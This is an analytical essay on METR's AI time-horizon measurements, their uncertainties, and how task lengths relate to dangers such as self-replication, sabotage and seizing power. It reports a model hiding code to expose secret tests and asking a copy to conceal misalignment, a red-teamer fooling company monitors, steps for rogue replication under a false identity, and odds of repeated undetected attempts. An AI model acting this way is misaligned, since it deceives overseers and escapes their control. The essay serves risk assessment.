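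METR suspects that the gap between Opus 4.6's results on public and private tasks mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the overall result. Most of the gap came from the RE-Bench tasks, which involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at that. The gap could also mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

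Errors in task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are more likely than others to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. This inflates the horizons of the best models.

To estimate how much errors in the task lengths inflate the time horizon, METR added more random errors, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR says it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

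Most of these changes lower the horizon, but at least one raises it. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths. In the HCAST collection, it counted only 286 of about 460 attempts and excluded the rest because they failed or had other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. A task that many professionals fail is presumably harder than the times of those who succeeded suggest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

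The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the same analysis, even though a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler names one possible bias that couldn't be tested with the available data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the listed lengths of those tasks would be too short relative to the easier ones, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

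Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's scale mean equal progress. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. When they let the data determine the shape, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the best of METR's versions, especially for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

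Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an "ability" score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore show accurately how fast ability has grown, even where its conversion into hours is off. This helps in judging whether progress is speeding up, but it helps less in judging whether a model could do a dangerous job that takes a person 100 hours, because that depends on the conversion. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship found so far between task length and difficulty will hold beyond 30 hours, where difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply.

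### The November 2026 update and the trend ahead

METR published new evaluations of public models in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

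METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A horizon measured on tasks that a program can score doesn't cover such work.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so horizons would have to double about four more times to reach 200 hours, somewhat more than a working month. If growth on the checkable tasks remains exponential, a naive extrapolation at the rate since 2023 on the enlarged task set, about 4.3 months per doubling, gives a date of July 2027. The faster rate since 2024 gives February 2027, and the original doubling time of seven months gives the middle of 2028.

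Kwa and colleagues expected models' time horizons to exceed one working month between late 2028 and early 2031 if the original trend continued. The dates calculated from Opus 4.6 are also uncertain, because its horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### How a time horizon differs from t-AGI

Both scales use human hours, and it is tempting to read a 12-hour horizon as a rung on Ngo's ladder, somewhere above one working day. The two quantities differ in almost every other respect:

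| | t-AGI | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of quantity | A standard that a system meets or fails for a given t | A length that researchers read off a fitted curve |
| Tasks | Most cognitive tasks | Mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score |
| People | Most experts in the task | Skilled professionals new to the project, counting only those who succeed |
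| Meaning of the time | A limit on how long the experts may work | How long the successful people took |
| What the AI must do | Produce a better result than the experts | Reach a pass mark |
| Reliability | Unspecified | Success half the time, averaged over tasks of that length |
| Limits on the AI | None on its time | A limit on time and on text |
| Groups of people | Covered by (t,n)-AGI | No equivalent |

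Most of these differences make a long horizon easier to achieve than a high t. A model can have a long horizon even if its strengths are concentrated in software, its work only just passes, and it fails half the time. On a task such as writing a program, it gets no extra credit for exceeding the pass mark, so a model that is better than the experts can have the same horizon as one that is merely acceptable.

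METR counts the agent's failures but leaves out people's, which has the opposite effect. Suppose that experts given eight hours for a certain kind of task finish it only 30% of the time, and that those who finish take about eight hours. An agent that succeeds at 40% of such tasks does better than the typical expert, as a t-AGI should, but its 50% horizon on those tasks would be less than eight hours.

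## Which dangers have been matched to which task lengths

*How likely is dangerous AI in the short term*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how far away a catastrophe was when the best AI systems had a time horizon of about two hours. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills 100 million people, or something worse, and considers only AI systems acting on their own. Causing one would probably take decades or even centuries of skilled human labour, so the post uses one working year, or 2,000 hours, as a cautious minimum. Reaching that from two hours would require a thousandfold increase, which would take about five years if horizons doubled every six months. The post gave a chance of about 3% that such an increase would happen within six months.

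The gap has since narrowed faster than that. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so horizons would have to grow about 170-fold to reach 2,000 hours. At the growth rates METR measured on its enlarged task set, that would happen in autumn 2028 (doubling every 131 days, the rate since 2023) or at the end of 2027 (doubling every 89 days, the rate since 2024). Whether those dates matter for safety depends on the argument that links task length to danger.

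### The argument and what would count against it

The argument has four premises:

1. A dangerous scenario breaks down into tasks, and each task has a length in human working time.
2. The longest task that nobody can split up determines how capable a system must be. Call its length the scenario's critical duration.
3. A system whose time horizon exceeds the critical duration can carry out the scenario.
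4. A system whose time horizon falls short of the critical duration cannot.

Some parts of a scenario may have no definite human length. For example, hiding from investigators takes as long as they keep looking, and its difficulty depends on how hard they try. Several experts could check for this problem by separately estimating the length of each step. If their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred, the scenario would have no usable critical duration. METR thinks its researchers' estimates for test tasks are usually much closer than that, but those tasks have clear endings and no opponents.

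Total labour is a poor guide to the critical duration. A commenter on *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term* points out that AI systems can write a billion words of fiction. At 500 words an hour, this would take a person 1,000 working years, but a system can do it one short story at a time. The commenter suggests using the "irreducible time horizon" of the hardest part instead, and doubts that a catastrophe requires any single task with an irreducible length of a year.

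Task length might not be the main obstacle. The commenter's example is a coordinated cyberattack on critical infrastructure around the world, which could plausibly kill 100 million people. In 2025 the commenter saw four obstacles to AI systems carrying this out alone: programming skill, following a decent plan without blundering, getting enough unmonitored computing power, and alignment. Only following the plan seemed to depend much on task length. The commenter would not have been very surprised if a system that could pull off the attack was still unreliable at day-long AI research tasks. Such a system would be good evidence that the length of the longest task doesn't determine the capability needed.

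There is already evidence that a long horizon alone is not sufficient. In November 2025, METR noted that agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. Tasks of the same length can also require very different abilities. In the discussion under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Byrnes compared two tasks that might each take a person a month: summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. He expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought the research would remain beyond language models without new algorithms. Ngo replied that AI would soon write a passable summary, but that it would be significantly longer before AI could beat the one a typical expert could write in a month.

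Safety assessments mostly rely on the last premise, that a system with a short horizon cannot carry out a long scenario. One counterexample would refute the strict form of this premise, and a 50% horizon is not a hard limit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. If that were a strict cut-off, it would have succeeded more often on tasks shorter than this than on longer ones. But according to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, it succeeded on a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and on about half of those that take four to sixteen.

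A system might also hide what it can do, which would make its measured horizon too short. METR looked for signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found none, but called its evidence weak. On the other hand, METR has found that agents rarely do as well in real situations as on its tests, so it treats the measured horizon as a rough upper bound on practical ability. If that's right, a short horizon is stronger evidence of safety than a long horizon is of danger.

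### Pairing dangers with task lengths

The table below pairs six dangers with the time a skilled person would need for the longest part of the work. Where the basis is "estimate", the pairing rests on a judgement of how long the work would plausibly take, not on a published figure.

| Danger | Human working time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness, such as recognising a test | Seconds to minutes | Estimate |
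| Deceiving an evaluator | Minutes for a lie, hours for tampering with a test | Estimate |
| Self-replication that survives attempts to stop it | More than 20 hours | METR |
| Sabotaging a project | An hour to several weeks | Estimate |
| Running a covert plan for weeks | Several days to a month | Ngo for plans in general; estimate for covert ones |
| Seizing power | A month to more than a year | *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term* and the comment on it |

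Situational awareness is barely a task, because it depends more on knowledge than on staying coherent. People recognise an exam immediately if they know what one looks like, and if they don't, concentrating for a month won't help. The position of situational awareness at the top of the table is therefore weak evidence about when AI systems acquire it.

Deceiving an evaluator can require technical work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, though a person could write such an instruction in a minute or two.

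How long sabotage takes depends on how closely people are watching. Putting a subtle error into an unchecked script might take an hour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, to test how hard it would be to get past the company's defences. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately.

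This result matters even more for covert plans that last for weeks. METR found that the most advanced models need to reason in written language to solve hard problems, so a longer plan means more incriminating text for a monitor to read. A month of covert work is riskier for a misaligned system than a month of honest work, even if the tasks are equally difficult. Ngo's one-month rung, which includes carrying out "medium-term plans" such as founding a startup, doesn't reflect this added risk. A covert plan may also consist mostly of waiting, which doesn't count toward its length in working time.

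The two figures for seizing power come from a disagreement about what happens at long horizons. The commenter who proposed the irreducible time horizon thinks it plausible that the first AI systems with *reliable* one-month horizons will be no more limited by task length than people are, and possible but unlikely that this will be true at one week. The commenter meant a "True Time Horizon" rather than METR's measurements, but found the claim fairly plausible for well-defined AI research tasks too. If the claim is right, no scenario has a critical duration much above a month, and systems could become dangerous before they reach the 2,000 hours in the original post.

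That would bring the danger forward by only ten to fifteen months at METR's two growth rates. A working month is 167 hours, so 2,000 hours is about 12 times as long, or 3.6 doublings. The word "reliable" could make a bigger difference, because a system succeeds only half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, which is not reliable.

### Ngo's forecasts for the end of 2025

If task length determines when dangerous capabilities appear, AI systems should manage dangerous tasks that take people seconds or minutes well before those that take days. Ngo's 2023 forecasts in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* offer a small test of this. He listed things he thought AI systems would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025. He expected most of them about nine months earlier, but allowed extra time because other people might apply different standards.

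Ngo expected AI systems to have human-level situational awareness, meaning that they would understand that they are neural networks and how their actions affect the world. He also expected them to beat any human at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes, and to pass the replication tests that the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had run on GPT-4. But he didn't expect them to be able to copy themselves out of secure servers, or to avoid detection if cloud companies looked for them. He expected the best humans to still be better at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days".

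The forecast about plans looks right for the date he chose. Near the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured. It was well under one working day, although the confidence interval in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* extended to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The forecast may not have stayed right for long. In February and March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do, all of which a multi-day plan might require.

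The same study supports Ngo's distinction between replicating and getting away with it. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

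The forecasts about situational awareness, replication tests and ten-minute tasks are harder to score. METR reported "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but that was in June 2026, and "substantial" is not a comparison with people. The best model the UK institute tested succeeded at least occasionally on most of RepliBench's families of tasks. Systems could therefore plausibly have passed the 2023 replication tests, but RepliBench is a different set of tests. METR's tests mainly cover software, so they cannot show whether AI systems beat everyone at every ten-minute office task.

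The order fits the ladder reasonably well, but this is weak support because Ngo says the predictions came mostly from his intuitions, with the framework as one influence. Someone who had never thought about task length could also have guessed that beating a determined investigation would be harder than noticing a test.

### Thresholds stated in hours

Anthropic used task length as an early warning. The version of its safety policy that took effect in October 2024, which AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces, sets a checkpoint at the ability to do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help. Anthropic treated this ability as a step towards automating AI research and towards other capabilities such as autonomous replication. If a model fell short of the checkpoint, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out the higher level, at which a model could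 do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which kept the same range of hours, the company would publish an update when a model reached the checkpoint and start testing directly for the higher level. Reaching the checkpoint did not mean that the model was dangerous. By then, Anthropic also aimed to have, or nearly have, security strong enough to protect model weights from most criminals and other non-state attackers. A checkpoint like this only has to come early enough, so Anthropic did not need to know the exact critical duration of any scenario.

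But an early-warning threshold stops being informative once models pass it. Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon was in the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range, and Opus 4.6's was above it, although a 50% success rate on METR's tasks may not be what Anthropic meant by "a wide range". In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling out that ability was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it published a comprehensive rewrite of the policy.

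Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Another threshold, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The concern is sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. A system could cross this second threshold without getting any better at long tasks, because a company gave it more access.

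METR has used a higher number of hours to assess two developments that it treats as precursors to takeover: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently and keep those resources when people try to shut the systems down. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, slightly above GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes. It then asked how long the horizons of OpenAI's models could become within six months.

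METR made a pessimistic estimate by combining the uncertainty in the model's horizon with the uncertainty in past growth, and by assuming that OpenAI might have had equally capable models for some time before releasing them. This gave a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought that most other reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too short for either precursor, so it rated the risk of takeover as very low unless the trend broke. It had reached a similar conclusion about further development of models like GPT-5.

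Twenty hours is therefore a level that METR considered safe, not an estimate of when danger begins. METR gave examples of tasks that it thought would take an expert longer, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. It also argued that replication would require much more reliability than its tests do, because the system would face police and fraud investigators. It acknowledged another path to takeover, in which agents sabotage AI companies without either precursor capability.

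By June 2026, METR could no longer tell which side of 20 hours a leading model was on. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup, so its horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
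| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure makes more sense for measuring programming ability than for assessing takeover risk, because a system trying to seize power can use any method that works. If it can steal a password in an hour, it doesn't matter that doing the job properly would take a month. Even so, the highest figure probably overstates the danger, because the model exploited flaws in a test environment that a real target may not have. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model could not fully automate AI research.

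METR's more recent proposals don't depend on a number of hours. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining incidents inside AI companies, whether a company's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up progress.

### A worked example: self-replication

The table lists six steps an AI system would take to copy itself to rented servers and keep running there. The only published figure is METR's estimate that an expert takes more than 20 hours to set up a language model so that it keeps running through hardware failures. The other figures are rough estimates for a skilled engineer.

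| Step | Hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Download a model whose weights are public | 1 | Estimate |
| Open a cloud account under a false identity | 4 | Estimate |
| Earn the first month's rent through small programming jobs | 30 | Estimate |
| Install the model on the rented machines and start it | 8 | Estimate |
| Make it keep running through hardware failures | More than 20 | METR |
| Build a network of copies that survives a search by cloud companies | 80 | Estimate |

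The steps add up to at least 143 hours, nearly a working month. The critical duration is shorter because it depends only on the longest task that can't be split up. Earning the rent takes 30 hours in total, but each job might take five hours. If one engineer has to design the hidden network as a whole, the critical duration is 80 hours.

The critical duration changes considerably with the details of the scenario. If nobody is searching for the copies, the last step disappears and it is a little over 20 hours. A system that can tolerate occasionally losing a machine, because it can start another copy elsewhere, could also skip the protection against hardware failures, which leaves eight hours. At the other extreme, a system whose weights are secret would first have to steal them from a well-defended company, which might take an expert 300 hours.

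The upper figure of 300 hours is nearly 40 times the lower figure of 8, a difference of a little over five doublings. At METR's two growth rates, horizons would take 15 to 23 months to grow that much. A forecast of when AI will be able to "self-replicate" could therefore be wrong by more than a year just because the forecaster had a different version of the scenario in mind.

The estimates agree roughly with what researchers have observed. The best public model of February 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so it should have completed the eight-hour version about half the time or more, but usually failed at the 80-hour one. In a study from the same period, METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't hide a large one. This comparison is loose because METR studied deployments inside AI companies and the estimates in the table are not independent of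 its results. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, models replicated from start to finish with some security steps left out, which also corresponds to an easy version of the scenario.

The RepliBench results fit less well. Every model the UK institute tested failed the identity check, which is part of one of the shortest steps in the table. These models could not replicate on rented servers because they failed a job that might take a person an afternoon, and a longer time horizon would not necessarily have helped.

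## Success half the time and plans that must not fail

In the replication example, a system with an 80-hour horizon would fail to build the hidden network about half the time. How much that protects people depends on whether the system can try again. If cloud companies find and delete the copies, it may never get another chance, but if nobody notices, it can start again. To estimate the odds in either case, we need to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, which a 50% horizon alone doesn't show.

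### An agent's half-life

The simplest proposal comes from Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human work. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, after getting this far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of H succeeds at a task of length t with probability

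P(success) = 0.5^(t/H)

H is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. So an agent with a time horizon of one day can't extend it to two just by doing a day's work twice. It has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

We would expect a constant hazard if a long task were a chain of small ones and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. Ord drew the resulting curves over METR's data for six agents. Overall, his curves fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, although they have one adjustable number instead of two. The model also explains why 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at nearly the same rate, since halving the hazard doubles both.

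The fit was checked only by eye, and Ord called for a formal test. With a constant hazard, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But a revised version of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts models' 80% horizons at a sixth to a quarter of their 50% horizons.

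People did not fit the model well either. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. However, the group also mixed stronger and weaker workers, which would produce the same pattern.

### What a 27-hour horizon implies

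In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table shows what such a horizon would imply under three assumptions about the shape of the curve. The second row uses a logistic curve that passes through the same 50% and 80% points as the constant-hazard curve. The third uses the average steepness in METR's original data. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives this as roughly 0.6 per doubling, which means that the odds of failure rise 1.8-fold each time task length doubles.

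| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 27 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 167-hour month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 1.4% |
| Logistic, same 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 38 minutes | 10% |
| Logistic, METR's average steepness | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 17% |

The first two curves agree at 8.7 and 27 hours, but the success rates they give for a month-long task differ sevenfold. A month is about six half-lives, so that estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

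The constant-hazard estimate for the month also depends heavily on H. If the 27-hour figure were too high or too low by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the estimate could be anything from 0.005% to 16%.

For a plan that must work the first time, the task lengths that matter most are the shorter ones, at which a system rarely fails. With a constant hazard, a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 90% chance of success only on plans that take a person about four hours or less. Requiring high reliability therefore delays when a plan becomes feasible. Ord calculated that 99% horizons would reach any given length about four years after 50% horizons did, assuming a doubling time of seven months. At the more recent rate of 131 days per doubling, the delay would be a little over two years.

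### One attempt or fifty

A 1.4% chance sounds reassuring, but a system that makes 50 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.5

An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. Fifty attempts at a task that takes a person a month would take less than 50 months, because agents usually work faster than people and many copies can run at once.

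What limits the number of attempts is the chance that a failure gives the system away. Let p be the chance of success per attempt and d the chance that a failure puts an end to all further attempts. If the system keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets stopped, its chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Eventual success at 1.4% per attempt | Eventual success at 10% per attempt |
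|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 18% |
| 10% | 12% | 53% |
| 1% | 59% | 92% |

Low reliability is thus good protection against a plan whose failure people notice and punish, such as an open attempt to seize power, but very little protection against one that a system can repeat unseen. People also have to understand the failures they notice. If a reviewer catches a deliberate bug but takes it for an honest mistake, the system can write another.

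The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries would therefore raise its success rate on such tasks from roughly 50% to about 67%, not to nearly 100%. If a misaligned system has only one target, such as the company that holds its weights, 50 attempts may achieve little more than one.

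With many targets, the correlation matters much less. Suppose a system can always break into 1.4% of companies and never into the others. Trying one randomly chosen company 50 times has only a 1.4% chance of success, but trying 50 different companies gives it about an even chance of finding a vulnerable one. The same applies to many misaligned systems that get one attempt each, if they differ enough not to fail for the same reason. People would at least get a warning from the first failures.

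The correlation between attempts also makes rehearsal more useful, which is a drawback for defenders. Suppose that, for tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third. Four successful rehearsals of such a task would raise its expected chance on the fifth attempt from 50% to 97%, since they would show that the task is probably one it can always do. Some evidence suggests that agents' successes do repeat in this way. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding on four runs out of four. This length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas it would be four times shorter if the hazard were constant and the runs independent.

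A misaligned system could rarely rehearse on an exact copy of its target, and no rehearsal would include the people who respond to the real attack. But it could probably practise breaking into a widely used program by installing a copy on its own computer.

### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

The 99% horizons in the table are extrapolations. METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A simple calculation gives a similar number, since a model would have to pass about 300 tasks in a row before we could be 95% confident that its success rate was above 99%. METR's enlarged set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model passed all of them, we could conclude with the same confidence only that it succeeds at more than 91% of such tasks.

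The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The tasks would need to be diverse and realistic enough to include the rare problems that cause agents to fail in actual use. METR adds that many of them would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people reliably.

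Fitting a curve to the existing results doesn't solve this problem. METR's logistic curve cannot fit high and low success rates separately, so if a model gets better at very hard tasks, its estimated 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at anything. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to 50% and 80% horizons, but we can't infer their current length from their growth rate.

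For the same reasons, a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can hand over tasks shorter than X hours. METR points out that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are harmful and hard to spot. Even when mistakes do little harm, checking can use up the time saved. Suppose a manager gives an agent a two-hour task with even odds of success, spends an hour checking the result, and redoes the work by hand if it is wrong. The manager spends two hours on average, the same as without the agent. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work people can delegate either, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

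Reliability in actual work may be far below what benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with ones calculated from data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For matching models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the benchmark horizons are converted from a general index of AI capability. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. This would be the same problem as METR's broken tasks, since even a perfect model would succeed on only 80% of tasks if a fifth of them were impossible.

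### Agents that repair their own mistakes

One objection to the half-life model is that agents notice errors and fix them. A programmer who writes a bug on Monday and finds it on Tuesday has not failed at the project, and newer models are much less likely than older ones to keep repeating an action that doesn't work.

This is a good objection to treating every slip as fatal, but it doesn't mean that agents are more reliable than their horizons suggest. METR scores the result at the end of a run, so a 27-hour horizon already takes into account any repairs the agent made along the way. In a hostile setting, some mistakes also can't be repaired, such as setting off an alarm that a security team notices.

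Repair could still change the shape of the curve. If agents made most of their fatal mistakes early, for example by misunderstanding the task, those that got through the first hours would be relatively safe. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) replaced the constant hazard with a declining one, after a new analysis of METR's data had fitted Weibull curves. These have an extra parameter, k, that describes how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower, and rises if k is higher. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had about 0.37.

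For a system with a 27-hour horizon, a k of 0.6 would raise the chance of completing a month of work from 1.4% to 13%. It would also cut the 99% horizon from 23 minutes to less than a minute and a half. A falling hazard would therefore make the system more likely to succeed at tasks far longer than its horizon, but less dependable in short, critical actions. However, METR's logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and in Ord's comparison the two gave 99% horizons that differed by a factor of 20. Ord concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

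Even the claim that the hazard falls may be a mistake. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate drops to 75% for one-hour tasks, but only from 47% to 44% between 10-hour and 20-hour tasks, because it fails nearly all of the harder kind at those lengths. The hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. Zhao proved that curves like those fitted to most agents are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task.

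Repeated runs can help to separate these cases, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and some evidence of a rising one for the five leading models in the original task set. In the enlarged set, this evidence disappeared when Zhao counted only tasks that people had been timed on.

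The reanalysis also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on a small scale with two open models, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each step depends on the last. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the task had 48. gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task continued to 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

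These were short puzzles rather than agent tasks, so they can't show whether the hazard rises or falls over a month of hacking or programming. But they suggest that a system's record on short tasks could overstate how well it would handle even the first steps of a long plan. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the model's error rate returned to about that of a short task.

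## Single long tasks and work that can be divided

Zhao's result suggests a way around a short horizon. If a model makes fewer mistakes when it gets the second half of a chain as a fresh task, an agent could cut a long project into short tasks and give each one to a new copy. A plan that takes a person a year might then consist of pieces that each take a few days at most, and a 27-hour horizon would limit the agent much less than it appears to.

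### What METR counts as one task

METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Searching ten million words for a few particular sentences isn't a long task either, because many people could search different parts at once. METR's example of work that can't easily be split is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what was tried before.

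METR also describes the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI system can replace half the time. In serial work, each step depends on earlier ones, so extra workers can't shorten it. But some serial work is easy to hand over. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The moves have to happen in order, so a thousand players would finish no sooner than one. They could still take one turn each, because a player who knows the strategy needs only the current position and the last move. Debugging is harder to hand over because much of what the next person needs is known only to the previous person.

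Extra agents speed up work only if they can do parts of it in parallel. Handing work from one agent to the next may not make it faster, but it can let a system with a short time horizon complete a long project. The critical duration of a dangerous scenario therefore depends on what agents can hand over to each other.

### Whether long projects come apart

Ngo ended his scale of task lengths at one year because he thinks longer projects can almost always be divided into shorter tasks. His example in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* is the proof of Fermat's last theorem. He accepts, though, that knowing the whole project often helps people.

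Cotra argues that work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Debugging one failing test, which takes an hour, is hard to share because each step depends on exactly what happened before. A simple browser game, which takes a day, has separate components, but they keep affecting each other. In a month-long project, different people can build the checkout page and the inventory system. If this pattern is strong enough, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work. The 2,000-hour minimum for catastrophe in *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term* would then offer little protection.

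Cotra doubts that this would fully work. It might take two months just to split a six-month project into parts that people could finish without seeing the whole. The planning would then be the longest indivisible task, so division would shorten the critical duration from six months to two, but not to 80 hours. However, agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far more detailed records than a human team would.

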